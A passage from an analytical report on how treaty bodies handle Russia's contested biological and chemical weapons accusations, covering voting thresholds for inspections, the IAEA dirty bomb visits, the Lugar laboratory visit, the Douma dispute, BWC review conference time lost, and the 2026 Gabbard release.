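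The larger meeting in September gives a similar result. By Lentzos's count, 42 of about 90 states, not including the two accused, rejected the charge. The same share of a 41-member council would be 19 votes, far short of the 31 needed. Even a charge that looks invented could therefore pass this filter if enough governments prefer not to take sides.

That might not have suited Russia. A government that knows its charge is false may not want inspectors to visit the site it has named, so the near certainty of an inspection could discourage it from requesting one. But the accuser might gain from the disruption, or hope that inspectors would find some harmless irregularity it could exploit.

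The test ban rule would almost certainly have stopped Russia. Russia's documents were not the kind of technical data the treaty requires, though a biological version of the rule would need its own definition of acceptable evidence. Russia and the eight states that backed its use of the procedure in September were about a tenth of the states attending, which corresponds to 5 votes on a council of 51. If all the neutral and silent states had joined them, they would have had about 26 votes, still short of the 30 required.

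But Russia would probably have escaped punishment. The test ban treaty's Executive Council normally needs 34 votes, two-thirds of all its members, to decide a matter of substance. The states that rejected the charge, including the accused, correspond to about 25 votes. Many governments that saw no case for an investigation would also have avoided calling Russia's request abusive. The treaty's threat of penalties may therefore deter a powerful accuser less than it appears to.

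The test ban rule's threshold of 30 votes out of 51 is close to the Security Council's nine out of 15, so a vote under that rule on a complaint with as little support as Russia's would have ended much as the real one did. The outcomes would differ when a violator has a permanent member of the Security Council on its side, because that member can veto a complaint that most members support.

### Violators with friends

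Any rule that lets governments stop an investigation can also help a guilty state whose allies vote to protect it. The danger is greatest in the Security Council. In November 2017 Russia vetoed renewing the mandate of an international team that had blamed the Syrian government for chemical attacks.

The conference of the Chemical Weapons Convention's members can decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority if consensus fails, according to The Trench. On 27 June 2018, members used this rule to create a team that could name those responsible for attacks in Syria. In November they defeated a Russian-backed challenge by 82 votes to 30, and the rest of the 193 members abstained or were absent, The Moscow Times (2018) reported.

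The two filters would treat a violator with friends differently, as those numbers show. Suppose a council of 51 had divided in the same proportions over an inspection in Syria. The 82 votes correspond to about 22, so the inspection would have fallen short of the 30 it needed under the test ban rule. Its supporters would have outnumbered its opponents by more than two to one, but it would still have failed because too many other governments took neither side.

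Under the chemical weapons rule, the same division of votes would easily have let the inspection go ahead. Stopping an inspection takes 31 votes on a council of 41, and Russia's side would have had about 24 even if every absent or abstaining state had joined it. The comparison is approximate, because council members attend more reliably than the membership as a whole, and a vote on a team's mandate is different from a vote on an inspection. Still, the rule gives a violator little protection unless about three-quarters of the council sides with it.

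Under that rule, innocent states must accept more inspections. How much this harms them depends on how well inspectors can protect legitimate secrets and how often states would abuse the right. The rule seems justified where a violator could hide its work in days. Requiring approval is less risky for a test ban, because its monitoring network can support or weaken a suspicion before anyone votes. Even so, a signal as weak as the one from Lop Nur in 2020 might not persuade 30 governments, whether or not China had tested a weapon.

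Neither abuse filter has been used in a real case. No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997, and the test ban treaty's procedure is not yet available. The only practical test of any of these three ways of deciding is the Security Council's vote of November 2022, on a charge with very little support.

Governments have passed up chances to request a challenge inspection. A week after the chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma on 7 April 2018, the United States and its allies bombed Syrian sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead. They may have preferred to act on the evidence they had, or feared that a clean result would help Syria. Other states may hold back to avoid revealing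 their intelligence or prompting a request in return. So the lack of abusive requests does not show that the filter deters them, since honest accusers have held back too.

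## Clearing the accused and protecting the inspectors

On 23 October 2022, Russia began claiming that Ukraine was preparing a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive with radioactive material added. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not secretly divert nuclear material to weapons, sent inspectors to three places that Russia had named. By 3 November, eleven days after the claim began, they had found no sign of the alleged work. On 2 November, the UN Security Council had rejected Russia's request for a biological weapons investigation. Russia's charge about the biological laboratories was by then almost eight months old, and no international team had investigated it.

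### The dirty bomb charge

Russia's defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, first made the dirty bomb allegation in phone calls to several NATO governments. The top diplomats of the United States, Britain and France replied in a joint statement that Russia could be using a false claim as a pretext to escalate the war, according to The National Interest's *UN Inspectors Shoot Down Russia’s ‘Dirty Bomb’ Claims*. Slovenia's government pointed out that one of the photographs Russia published came from Slovenia's nuclear waste agency and showed smoke detectors.

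Ukraine asked the IAEA in writing to send inspectors. On 25 October the agency announced visits to two sites, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *IAEA finds no evidence of Ukraine building a ‘dirty bomb’* (2022). Its inspectors had started by 31 October and finished by 3 November. The New Daily's *UN officials find no sign of Ukraine ‘dirty bomb’* (2022) reports that they also visited a third site that Russia had mentioned. The three sites were a nuclear research institute in Kyiv, a mining and processing plant in Zhovti Vody, and a machine-building plant in Dnipro.

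The IAEA (2022) said its inspectors had "unfettered access" and did everything they had planned. They compared what they saw with information from Ukraine and found no indications of undeclared nuclear activities or materials. They also took environmental samples, in which laboratories can detect tiny traces of past work with nuclear material.

The laboratories needed more time than the inspectors. On 16 November the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told its Board of Governors that the laboratories were still checking the samples, according to the Russian state news agency TASS. The next day, without waiting for the results, the board adopted a resolution that welcomed Grossi's assessment. Russia and China voted against it, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *IAEA does not find evidence of ‘dirty bombs’ in Ukraine* (2022). The resolution also called on Russia to stop all actions against Ukraine's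 nuclear facilities, so the two votes do not show that either country disputed the inspectors' findings.

Ukraine had long accepted regular inspections under a safeguards agreement, the treaty that gives the IAEA its right to check a country's nuclear material, so the agency could move quickly without anyone having to negotiate a mandate or win a vote first. Grossi said that inspectors had also visited one of the first two sites a month earlier and found nothing undeclared there, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA inspectors to be based in more Ukrainian sites*. At that site, they mainly needed to find out what had changed since the last visit.

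The inspectors cleared only three places in Ukraine. A dirty bomb could use radioactive caesium from a hospital or factory instead of uranium or plutonium, and IAEA safeguards do not track such sources. Russia could also have claimed that its warning had made Ukraine abandon the plan. But Russia chose the places itself. If it had real information about them, the inspectors had a good chance of finding some trace, and the fact that they found none counts heavily against the charge.

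### The visit to the Lugar laboratory

Georgia had no inspectorate to call on when Russia accused it of hosting American weapons research at the Lugar laboratory near Tbilisi. In late July 2018, it invited all BWC members to visit the laboratory. This was the fifth such voluntary visit; France had hosted the first in 2013. According to *Voluntary Transparency Initiatives* (2024), a comparison by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, Georgia's only aim was to raise confidence in its compliance, whereas Morocco's visit the year before had also aimed to improve national rules and cooperation.

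Seventeen countries accepted, and their 19 experts and diplomats toured the site with three observers on 14 and 15 November, according to Georgia and Germany's *Building Confidence through Transparency* (2018). The United States, Britain and Germany took part, as did Iraq, Kazakhstan, Mali and Myanmar. Germany offered to pay for travel so that poorer countries could come.

The visitors saw all the ordinary laboratories, and four experts with suitable training spent three hours in the high-containment one. They interviewed staff, read documents and watched a demonstration of the system that tracks each pathogen sample. They also entered the rooms rented by a US Army research institute, where nine American military staff worked. They checked floor areas, staff numbers and pathogens against Georgia's annual report to BWC members. They reported that they had "observed nothing that was inconsistent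 with prophylactic, protective and other peaceful purposes".

Lentzos (2018), one of the observers, published a separate account, *Transparency visit to the Lugar Center, Georgia*, that helps in judging that sentence. Some of the high-containment space had failed certification, and staff used it for less dangerous work. An outsider who saw only the building plans might have suspected hidden capacity. The terms of the visit let the hosts limit access case by case for reasons such as national security, but the visitors left confident that they had seen everything. They took no samples and could not bring cameras. Escorts took photographs at the visitors' request, and the hosts kept the photographs.

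Georgia also treated the visit as a public relations event. More than a dozen journalists met the visitors' bus, and the deputy foreign minister called the visit a "tool to counter false media propaganda". Many visitors could not ask questions in front of the press because their governments had not authorised them to speak. Later, in private, they took nearly three hours to write eleven paragraphs. Lentzos saw no real disagreement among them, but they knew how others would use the text.

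Russia had refused to take part and called the visit a "propaganda exercise", according to Civil.ge, a Georgian news site. In May 2020 the Russian foreign ministry said that the visitors' check had not been comprehensive, Agenda.ge reported. When Georgia again offered to receive Russian specialists, the ministry demanded access to every building and any document, and wanted no other country or international organisation present, according to InterPressNews' *Russian Foreign Ministry says Russian specialists should have access to all buildings*. Georgia insisted on a multinational team that could include Russians, according to Caucasus Watch's *Georgia to allow Russian experts access to Lugar Center, Russia protests again*.

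Russia's demand for full access was reasonable, and any serious inspector would make it, but its demand to visit alone was unreasonable because other governments would have had only Russia's word against Georgia's. Georgia's offer of a mixed team was better for finding out the truth, because Russian experts could have asked the hardest questions in front of witnesses.

Georgia and Russia even disagree about whether Russia was ever invited. Georgia's foreign ministry says it invited Russian experts in 2018 and received a "strict refusal". Grigory Karasin, a Russian senator who handled talks with Georgia, said Moscow had sought access since 2019 without receiving an official invitation, according to 1TV's *Gregoriy Karasin*. Both may be right, because the July 2018 letter went to all BWC members, while Karasin was talking about later exchanges.

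Russia's complaint about the quality of the check has some merit. Georgia gave sixteen weeks' notice, and a guilty laboratory could have used that time to move people and equipment. Suppose an observer sees a 10 per cent chance that a laboratory hides weapons work. Suppose also that an innocent laboratory would pass an inspection 95 per cent of the time, and a guilty one with months to prepare would pass 60 per cent of the time. A good report is then 0.63 times as likely from a guilty laboratory as from an innocent one, and this likelihood ratio should lower the observer's estimate from 10 per cent to about 7. If inspectors arrived at short notice with sampling equipment, and a guilty laboratory could pass only 10 per cent of the time, the ratio would be about 0.1 and the estimate would fall to about 1 per cent.

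The percentages are invented, but they show why the hosts and their critics could both exaggerate. Sundelson and colleagues count the experts from 17 countries among those who have refuted or dismissed Russia's claims. But the visit's terms did not ask the team for a formal judgement on compliance. Georgia's foreign ministry says that the BWC members' meeting in December 2018 gave the report "full approval and support". Lentzos, however, records that delegations at a public event during that meeting questioned the method and the use of sampling, and raised the risk of politically motivated conclusions.

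### The Douma dispute

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the Chemical Weapons Convention, has permanent staff, laboratories and a legal mandate. Russia and Syria still attacked its work after dozens of people died in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus, on 7 April 2018. Survivors and Western governments blamed a chemical attack by Syrian government forces. Russia and Syria said that rebels had staged it. They were accusing others of fabricating a treaty violation, and they soon extended that accusation to the inspectors.

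Syria asked for OPCW inspectors on 10 April. They did not enter Douma until 21 April, two weeks after the attack. By then the Syrian government and Russian military police controlled the town. In March 2019 the OPCW's fact-finding mission reported "reasonable grounds" to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine gas, as a weapon. Its mandate did not allow it to name a culprit.

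A separate OPCW team, created to identify those responsible for attacks in Syria, worked on the case from January 2021 to December 2022. In January 2023 it reported that at least one helicopter of an elite Syrian unit, the Tiger Forces, had dropped two cylinders of chlorine on two apartment buildings. It named 43 people killed by the gas, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*. The team also used the standard of "reasonable grounds", which is lower than a criminal court's but which the OPCW described as normal for international fact-finding.

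### Two inspectors object

Two OPCW employees disputed the mission's work. Ian Henderson, an engineer, studied the two gas cylinders and argued that someone had more likely placed them by hand than dropped them from the air. A group of British academics sympathetic to the staging theory published his paper in May 2019. Brendan Whelan, a chemist, had been the main author of the mission's first draft. Whelan (2026) says in The Grayzone that the final report left out German toxicologists' opinion ruling out chlorine as the cause of the deaths. He says it also failed to mention that levels of certain chlorinated chemicals at the site were no higher than one would expect in nature.

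The OPCW replied that Henderson's paper dealt with responsibility for the attack, which lay outside the mission's mandate, and told him to give it to the team that would investigate that question. Its Director-General, Fernando Arias, told member states in 2020 that the two men had incomplete information and "could not accept that their views were not backed by evidence". Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them* (2026) gives the fullest account of this exchange, though its author has also written a book against the staging theory. According to Al-Bab, the mission's final report dealt with most of the material that critics accused the OPCW of suppressing.

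Al-Bab also points out that Whelan's own draft did not rule out a chemical attack. It listed "a non chemical-related incident" as one possible explanation for the deaths and reached no conclusion. Whelan writes that his March 2019 letter to Arias protested bias in the investigation and did not dispute that an attack had happened.

If the German experts doubted that chlorine could have killed people so quickly, their doubt was relevant, and readers should have been able to see it beside the mission's reasons for reaching a different view. But such doubt does not show that anyone staged the attack. ScheerPost (2026), a website that supports Whelan, acknowledges that a faked attack would leave the deaths of more than 40 people unexplained. Henderson's paper does not explain the deaths either, because it is about the cylinders.

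The OPCW handled the dissent badly even if its conclusion was right. Whelan quotes an internal email, disclosed in his later legal case, in which two employees were told on the Director-General's instructions not to "engage with this person". In 2020 the OPCW censured him for breaching confidentiality. In late 2025 the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears staff disputes at international bodies, ruled that the OPCW had denied him due process, and awarded him €20,000. The tribunal did not rule on the evidence from Douma, as even Almassian admits in *Whistleblower Vindicated*, a sympathetic account, though Whelan's supporters called the ruling a vindication.

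Secrecy made the dispute worse. The OPCW kept its witnesses and outside experts anonymous to protect them from pressure, and in Syria it had good reason to. But readers then had to trust conclusions whose basis they could not examine. When a paper leaked, the OPCW could not rebut it fully without publishing more of the information it had promised to protect.

### Attacks on the inspectorate

Russia also targeted the OPCW more directly. In April 2018 Dutch authorities caught four Russian intelligence officers trying to break into the organisation's wireless network from a neighbouring car park. The next day Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, read from a confidential laboratory report on the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in England. He said the laboratory had found BZ, an incapacitating chemical that Western armies had used, and suggested that BZ was the real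 poison.

The laboratory did find BZ. According to Al-Bab, the OPCW explained a few days later that the BZ came from a control sample it had sent to test whether the laboratory was doing its job properly. Selective quotation had made this precaution against error look like evidence of a cover-up. The OPCW might have prevented some of the confusion by explaining in advance that it sends such samples, without revealing what they contain.

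When the OPCW blamed Syria for other attacks that took place in 2017, Russia's mission complained that investigators had broken the rules for collecting and keeping evidence, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Moscow, Damascus Reject OPCW Accusations on Chemical Weapons Attacks*. The principle behind this complaint is sound, because inspectors who receive a sample from someone else need to know who took it, where it has been and whether anyone could have tampered with it. But a government that delays inspectors, and an ally that supports it, can help create the gaps in custody that they later complain about.

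### What has come out since Assad fell

Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad on 8 December 2024. Within weeks, two doctors and a nurse who had treated the wounded in Douma told the news agency AFP that his government had coerced them into giving false testimony to the international investigators. One of them, the surgeon Mohammed al-Hanash, said officials had told him they knew where his family was, according to Al-Monitor (2024). In The World's *Survivors of Assad regime’s chemical attacks are demanding justice — and support* (2025), Tawfik Diab, who lost his children in the attack, also said the government had forced him to lie about it.

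These witnesses now live under a government that has strong reason to welcome such statements, so their accounts need the same scrutiny as the earlier ones. But a threat against one's family is a strong reason to lie, and the accounts fit the OPCW's findings. They greatly weaken any argument for staging that relies on what medics said in 2018. They do not explain how the cylinders ended up where they did, which is the question Henderson raised.

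Documents may help more. A flight order for 7 April 2018, if one survives, would be more useful than another study of the cylinders. The OPCW (2025) called the political change an opportunity to establish the full extent of Syria's chemical weapons programme, and Al-Bab's *OPCW chief meets Syrian leader for chemical weapons talks* (2025) reports that the OPCW is still investigating past attacks. Assad's government had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW has since heard of more than 100 others that may have been involved. By spring 2026 its inspectors had visited over 20 of these, and Syria had handed over 37 sealed boxes with more than 50,000 pages.

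### What made an answer quick or slow

| | Dirty bomb, 2022 | Lugar laboratory, 2018 | Douma, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for entry | Existing safeguards agreement and Ukraine's request | Georgia's invitation | OPCW mission, at Syria's request |
| Time to reach the site | About 8 days after the charge | 16 weeks after the invitation | 14 days after the attack |
| Earlier data for comparison | Inspection of one site a month before | Georgia's annual reports | None from inspectors |
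| Samples | Taken for IAEA laboratories | Not taken | Taken late; meaning disputed |
| Findings | 11 days after the charge | On the second day of the visit | 11 months for the fact of an attack; almost 5 years for the culprit |

The IAEA saved weeks because it had standing authority. Georgia, by contrast, had to find visitors, write rules for them and arrange for Germany to pay their fares. At Douma, the OPCW had inspectors ready, but a Russian veto five months earlier had left no one authorised to identify the attacker. OPCW members had to create a new team to do that while the evidence aged.

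All three accused governments, including Syria, invited inspectors. An invitation is therefore weak evidence of innocence unless the inspectors can choose where to go and whom to interview, and witnesses can talk to them without fear of reprisals. The medics from Douma said that Syrian security officials had spoken to them before they met investigators.

Earlier data help because inspectors can look for a change, which is easier than proving a negative. Whelan's objection about chlorinated chemicals is partly about a lack of such data, since resolving it depends on knowing how much of these chemicals the wood and concrete in an ordinary Douma building contain. Georgia's annual reports were a weaker basis for comparison than an earlier inspection, because Georgia wrote them itself, but they still committed Georgia to figures that the visitors could check.

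Samples would have been less useful at the Lugar laboratory than at a uranium plant. A swab that showed plague bacteria would only have confirmed what the laboratory had declared. Genetic analysis might have revealed an altered strain, but that would have required Georgia to let visitors take away material that could be dangerous or commercially valuable.

The rules for the Lugar visit required the visitors' summary to include every view if they disagreed. A rule like that would have helped the OPCW. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly requires inspectors on regular and challenge inspections to attach differing observations to their reports, but the Douma mission worked outside those procedures. If the OPCW had published Whelan's objections in 2019 with a technical reply to each, member states could have compared the two, and a leak would have had less value. An inspectorate would still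 need to protect names. A hostile government would also quote the objections and ignore the replies, but one did that anyway with the leaked papers.

### Whether inspectors make the difference

Comparing the two charges Russia made in 2022 supports the view that a treaty with inspectors withstands invented charges better than one without. Grossi could tell the IAEA's board that trained inspectors had visited the sites in question with instruments. The UN's disarmament officials could not say the same about the biological laboratories because they had no mandate to inspect them.

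But inspectors were not the only difference between the two charges. The nuclear charge named three sites in territory Ukraine controlled. The biological charge was far broader, and Russia held some of the laboratories. The IAEA's board could also adopt its resolution over Russia's objection, while BWC members needed consensus. If BWC members had had inspectors but kept that rule, Russia could still have stopped them from endorsing a report that found no violation, although they could have read it.

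Nuclear material is also easier to check than biological research. Governments under safeguards account for their uranium and plutonium by weight, so both sides can measure any gap in the accounts. A laboratory can regrow bacteria from a single vial, so an inventory is much less informative.

The inspectors' findings on Douma did not end the argument, and eight years later people who reject them are still campaigning against the OPCW. An influential inspectorate is also worth discrediting, so it gives an accuser a target that the BWC does not. But the campaign did not stop the treaty's members from acting. They suspended Syria's voting rights and barred it from holding office after it missed a 90-day deadline to comply with their demands. They could do this because enough governments accepted the inspectors' work despite Russia's objections.

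The dirty bomb charge is the only one of the three cases in which inspectors with full access investigated a probably invented accusation, and one success is not much to generalise from. If the BWC had had inspectors in March 2022, they could have compared the laboratories' records with earlier inspections and looked for production equipment that disease surveillance does not need. But they would have arrived after staff had destroyed some of the pathogens, and would have had to decide whether the missing samples matched the records. That might have taken weeks if there were good records from before the war. Otherwise, inspectors would have found Russia's claim of a clean-up as hard to disprove as diplomats did.

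## Dealing with a charge that returns after it has failed

Russia lost the Security Council vote on 2 November 2022. Twenty-six days later the ninth review conference of the BWC opened in Geneva, and Russia repeated its charge there. The conferences are five years apart, so members cannot easily make up time spent on an old dispute.

### Three hours at the review conference

Sundelson and colleagues used the UN's recordings of the conference to measure how much time the charge took up. Sundelson listened to all of them and timed every statement about Russia's claims, including those about the Lugar laboratory in Georgia. She also counted related business, such as proposals that grew out of the charge and interruptions it provoked. The total was 184.95 minutes, or 5.47 per cent of the recorded time. The real figure is probably higher, because six of the 30 formal sessions were wholly or partly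 closed and nobody recorded the informal talks.

Russia used 83.5 of those minutes. For each minute it spoke, everyone else together spent about 1.2 minutes on the same subject. The Western group used 46.5 minutes and the Eastern European group 29.2. Lentzos writes in *Biological weapon disarmament and non-proliferation* that Russia had belonged to the Eastern European group but left during the conference to form a regional group with no other members.

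When speakers addressed the charge directly, they spent 49 minutes treating it as legitimate and 45.1 minutes treating it as illegitimate. But the members were not evenly divided. Russia accounted for 46.4 of the 49 minutes, and China was the only other country that treated the charge as legitimate. Among the critics, only the United States and Georgia made statements longer than three minutes. The rest typically took less than a minute to dismiss the charge, and many added that the September meeting had already dealt with it.

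Sundelson and a second researcher also studied Russia's own statements and identified five frames, meaning ways of presenting an issue that steer an audience's judgement:

- Russia was a constructive member of the treaty, while the United States and Ukraine were destructive.
- The dispute set the West against everyone else, and only Western countries doubted the evidence.
- The charge proved that the treaty needed a verification system, which the United States had blocked in 2001.
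- Russia had detailed evidence about pathogens, projects and patents.
- The matter remained unresolved.

The third frame could appeal to members that have wanted verification for decades, whatever they think of the laboratories. The last two can work even if they persuade nobody. Turkey, for instance, took the floor to explain that a Turkish company's drones did not carry equipment for biological weapons, and so spent more of the conference's time on a claim it rejected. Calling the matter unresolved gives Russia a reason to raise it at every later meeting.

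### What the members lost

A few objections probably did more damage than the lost hours. When NATO's representative began to denounce Russia's "profoundly irresponsible campaign of disinformation", Russia raised a point of order, which lets a delegation interrupt a speaker it thinks is breaking the rules. Russia argued that intergovernmental organisations had no formal right to speak. The president of the conference tried and failed to find a compromise in private, and the organisations that had not yet spoken lost their turn.

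Russia raised the point again a year later. At the members' annual meeting in December 2023, it refused to adopt the rules of procedure unless they barred oral statements by intergovernmental and non-governmental organisations, and it cited NATO's speech as a reason. Delegates who had travelled to Geneva had to wait while the chair tried and failed to resolve the dispute.

Russia also used the charge against proposals on other subjects. Panama wanted the treaty's work to take account of differences between men and women, and France, Senegal and Togo proposed an online platform for sharing good practice in laboratory safety and security. Russia answered that members should first deal with the alleged breaches in Ukraine. Under the consensus rule, Russia's objection kept both proposals out of the conference's decisions, though they appear in an annex.

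The largest loss was the Final Declaration, the section in which members review how each article of the treaty has been working. In the second part of *Biological Weapons Convention*, Lentzos and Francese, who was on the Italian team that presided over the conference, describe how this happened. Russia insisted on wording that called for a consensual solution to its allegations. The United States and Ukraine would accept only a note that the September meeting and the Security Council vote had taken place, because anything more could help Russia continue the argument. The president finally cut the whole section.

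A few weeks earlier, the same governments had agreed on a neutral description. The General Assembly's disarmament committee adopted its annual BWC resolution without a vote, after its drafters added a paragraph about the September meeting. According to Lentzos, the paragraph recorded only that Russia had asked for the meeting and presented its questions, that Ukraine and the United States had responded, and that there was no consensus on an outcome. At the review conference, Russia was no longer satisfied with a factual reference like this.

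Sundelson and colleagues cannot separate the effects of Russia's charge from those of the war, and they accept that Russia might have interrupted NATO's representative whatever he or she was saying. Their analysis of frames shows how Russia argued but not whether it changed anyone's mind. Members had also failed to agree on a final declaration at the review conference of 2001 and 2002, after the United States rejected a verification protocol, so a conference can end without a declaration even when there is no charge like Russia's. But in 2022 members could not agree on wording about the charge itself, so the charge was at least the immediate cause of that failure.

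At the conference, members still set up the working group on strengthening the treaty and put compliance and verification on its agenda, a subject that had been absent for two decades.

### How the charge came back

In March 2023 a commission of the Russian parliament concluded that the United States had been carrying out plans since 1991 for the "military biological exploitation" of post-Soviet countries. Russia sent the commission's report to the treaty's members that year. The Russian Foreign Ministry (2024) referred to it again in December 2024 and complained that Russia's concerns had "not received a response". The United States and Ukraine had spent two days responding in September 2022, though Russia was entitled to find their answers inadequate.

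China kept asking its own questions. In October 2023 its delegate told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that Washington had not meaningfully clarified its "bio-military activities", according to the United Nations summary of the meeting.

Vorontsov (2025) opened his speech to the same committee in October 2025 by praising the BWC as a pillar of international security. TASS's *Ukraine may still be developing components for biological weapons* quotes him as saying, apparently in the same speech, that work on weapons components "was, or still is, conducted" close to Russia. The claim as quoted gives no year and names no laboratory, so Ukraine could hardly disprove it.

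In 2026 Russian officials widened the charge. On 9 April Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, accused NATO and especially the United States of breaking the treaty through more than 300 medical laboratories in Asia, Africa and Europe. He said they used artificial intelligence and synthetic biology to develop pathogens faster. He offered no documents, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques* (2026).

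In May Gennady Gatilov, Russia's ambassador in Geneva, accused Germany of running its own military biological programme in Ukraine. *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind*, published by the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, links the suspicion to Germany's missing annual report to treaty members in 2026, the first it had failed to file in 40 years. A missing report is weak evidence of a weapons programme, since many members do not file. But because Germany had always filed before, an accuser could present the gap as a sign that something had changed.

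The charge played a smaller part in the working group's negotiations in 2026. The February session made only "modest progress", according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026). In August, CBW Events records, Russia pressed the group to consider its proposal that members report on military laboratories abroad, which was similar to one it had made at the 2022 conference. The idea has some merit whatever Russia's motive, because declaring such laboratories gives other members something to check. It would be useful only if every member, including Russia, reported all its foreign work.

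Russia and Iran were the two delegations that had objected to the group's draft report in recent sessions. A week before the August session, their ministers agreed to cooperate more closely on the BWC. But the United States also held up parts of the text, including wording on legally binding verification and on money from donors outside the treaty. Other governments disagreed about economic sanctions and controls on exports of biological materials. On the second day, the chair said that members had formally approved 90.6 per cent of the text. They did so on the understanding that nothing binds them until they accept the whole document, so one delegation can still stop it.

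The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports progress in August on a system for reviewing new science, though perhaps not enough to finish on time. The group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December. The members' annual meeting of 14 to 16 December will set the dates of the 2027 review conference. The chair wants measures that can take effect at that conference, because the next one is not due until 2032. Another deadlock over a paragraph about Russia's charge could therefore delay those measures by five years.

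### The American release of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 Russia gained support from inside the accused government for the first time. Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced "new evidence" that the United States had funded more than 120 "biolabs" in over 30 countries, including Ukraine. Her office published the announcement as *DNI Gabbard Reveals Evidence of U.S. Taxpayer-Funded Global Biolab Program* (2026).

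Gabbard wrote that powerful people had hidden the laboratories' existence and that members of the Biden administration had lied about it. She said many of the laboratories had worked with hazardous pathogens under very little oversight, and that some of this work was gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily.

But Gabbard did not claim in the release that any laboratory had made weapons, or that the United States or Ukraine had broken the BWC. Her example from Ukraine concerned safety. American intelligence agencies had warned that one laboratory probably held dangerous pathogens and that Russian forces might attack, seize or damage it.

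Much of this had been public for years. On 8 March 2022 Victoria Nuland, a senior State Department official, told a Senate committee that Ukraine had biological research facilities and that she feared Russian troops would seize them. Three days later the American ambassador told the Security Council about the American support. In April the American mission in Geneva published a fact sheet on American help to partner countries, which gave the number of Ukrainian facilities as 46. A government trying to hide the laboratories' existence would hardly have made these disclosures.

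Pandora Report (2026), a biodefence newsletter from George Mason University, describes the four slides that Gabbard published as evidence. One was a draft memo with unresolved comments in the margins, which someone had blacked out. Another was a map that the newsletter calls "grossly inaccurate". The other two contained charts based on US budget data and an American company's work. None came from a finished intelligence assessment. Laura Loomer, a right-wing activist who supports President Trump, pointed out that the last two slides came from a Russian briefing.

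The newsletter's editors, who are firm critics of Gabbard, conclude that the slides do not support any of her allegations. That conclusion goes too far if it includes the funding, which is real. But the slides, as the editors describe them, do not show a cover-up or any work on weapons.

Her supporters have a point about how some people answered the charge in 2022. Fact-checkers and commentators sometimes denied that there were "US biolabs" in Ukraine, meaning laboratories that Americans owned or ran. A reader who thought they meant that the United States had nothing to do with any Ukrainian laboratory would reasonably feel misled on learning about the funding. Denying the weapons work and describing the laboratories would have been safer.

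Ukraine's foreign ministry replied at once that the country had never developed, produced or stockpiled biological weapons and that the consultations of 2022 had closed the matter, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026). It also said that all the laboratories in the foreign assistance programmes were ordinary institutions of the public health and veterinary systems. But if Russia's 2022 document about aid to four defence ministry laboratories was genuine, this description was incomplete and gave Russia an easy way to question the rest of the reply. The foreign ministry could have acknowledged those laboratories too.

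### What Russia made of the release

On 19 June Lieutenant General Alexey Rtishchev, who commands Russia's radiation, chemical and biological protection troops, said Gabbard had confirmed Russia's statements about American funding for "military biological research". According to the Russian state media report *New Evidence Points to Military-Focused Biolab Research in Ukraine* (Sputnik, 2026), he promised to raise the documents internationally as further evidence that Ukraine had violated the treaty.

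Gabbard had written about funding, secrecy and safety, and Rtishchev added the claim that the research was military. He also complained that she had left out the projects code-named UP, which he considered the clearest examples of military work, so she had not confirmed his strongest point. If Loomer was right about the slides, Russia was also citing some of its own material, which now carried an American intelligence logo. The AIDS story of the 1980s had similarly appeared to gain support that actually came from its own source.

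Observers can use the likelihood ratio to help judge how much the release should count. They would expect to find American budget figures for Ukraine's laboratories whether the money paid for a secret weapons programme or for disease surveillance. The ratio is therefore close to one, and the release should hardly change their estimate of whether Ukraine hosted such a programme.

The release may even count slightly in favour of the accused. Gabbard had access to secret files, had searched them for months by her own account, and wanted to expose her predecessors' conduct, yet she alleged no weapons work. This evidence is limited because she may have missed something or held it back, and she had ordered the intelligence agencies to collect more.

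Gabbard left office on 19 June, but Russian officials kept making the charge. In September deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov told journalists that the United States and Ukraine had not answered Russia's questions. He took this as proof that they could not dispute its facts, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026).

The state outlet RT (2026) reported that Vorontsov told the General Assembly's disarmament committee on 20 October that Moscow was waiting for answers from Washington. *Demuestran que el Pentágono respaldó el desarrollo de armas biológicas en Ucrania*, an article in the Venezuelan newspaper Últimas Noticias, reports him as saying that work on biological components for military purposes had taken place in Ukraine and was continuing with American money. That would be a firmer claim than the "was, or still is" of a year earlier, though the difference may only reflect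 the newspaper's paraphrase. The article also presents Gabbard's release as support for Russia, but does not make clear whether Vorontsov mentioned it.

### What experiments on correction have found

Fazio, Rand and Pennycook found in 2019 that repetition tends to make a claim more believable, even an implausible one, which is a reason to answer a charge that keeps returning. But answering takes time and draws more attention to the charge, so it matters how well corrections work.

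*Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions* (Schmid and Betsch, 2019) reports six experiments with a total of 1,773 participants. People heard or read someone casting doubt on established science, such as vaccination. Their attitudes toward the science worsened most when nobody replied. A reply helped if it gave the facts or exposed the misleading technique, such as demanding impossible proof. Doing both worked no better than doing one. A delegate with two minutes to speak could therefore explain how Russia keeps adding questions, without going through each laboratory.

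*Debunking* (Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) combined results from 52 samples with 6,878 participants. Corrections reduced the influence of false claims by 1.14 to 1.33 standard deviations, where 0.8 usually counts as a large effect. But the beliefs of people who had received a correction still differed by 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations from those of people who had never heard the false claim. More detailed corrections went with larger reductions but also, to the researchers' surprise, with more lingering belief. So a full rebuttal should help, but it is unlikely to restore the opinions people held before the accusation.

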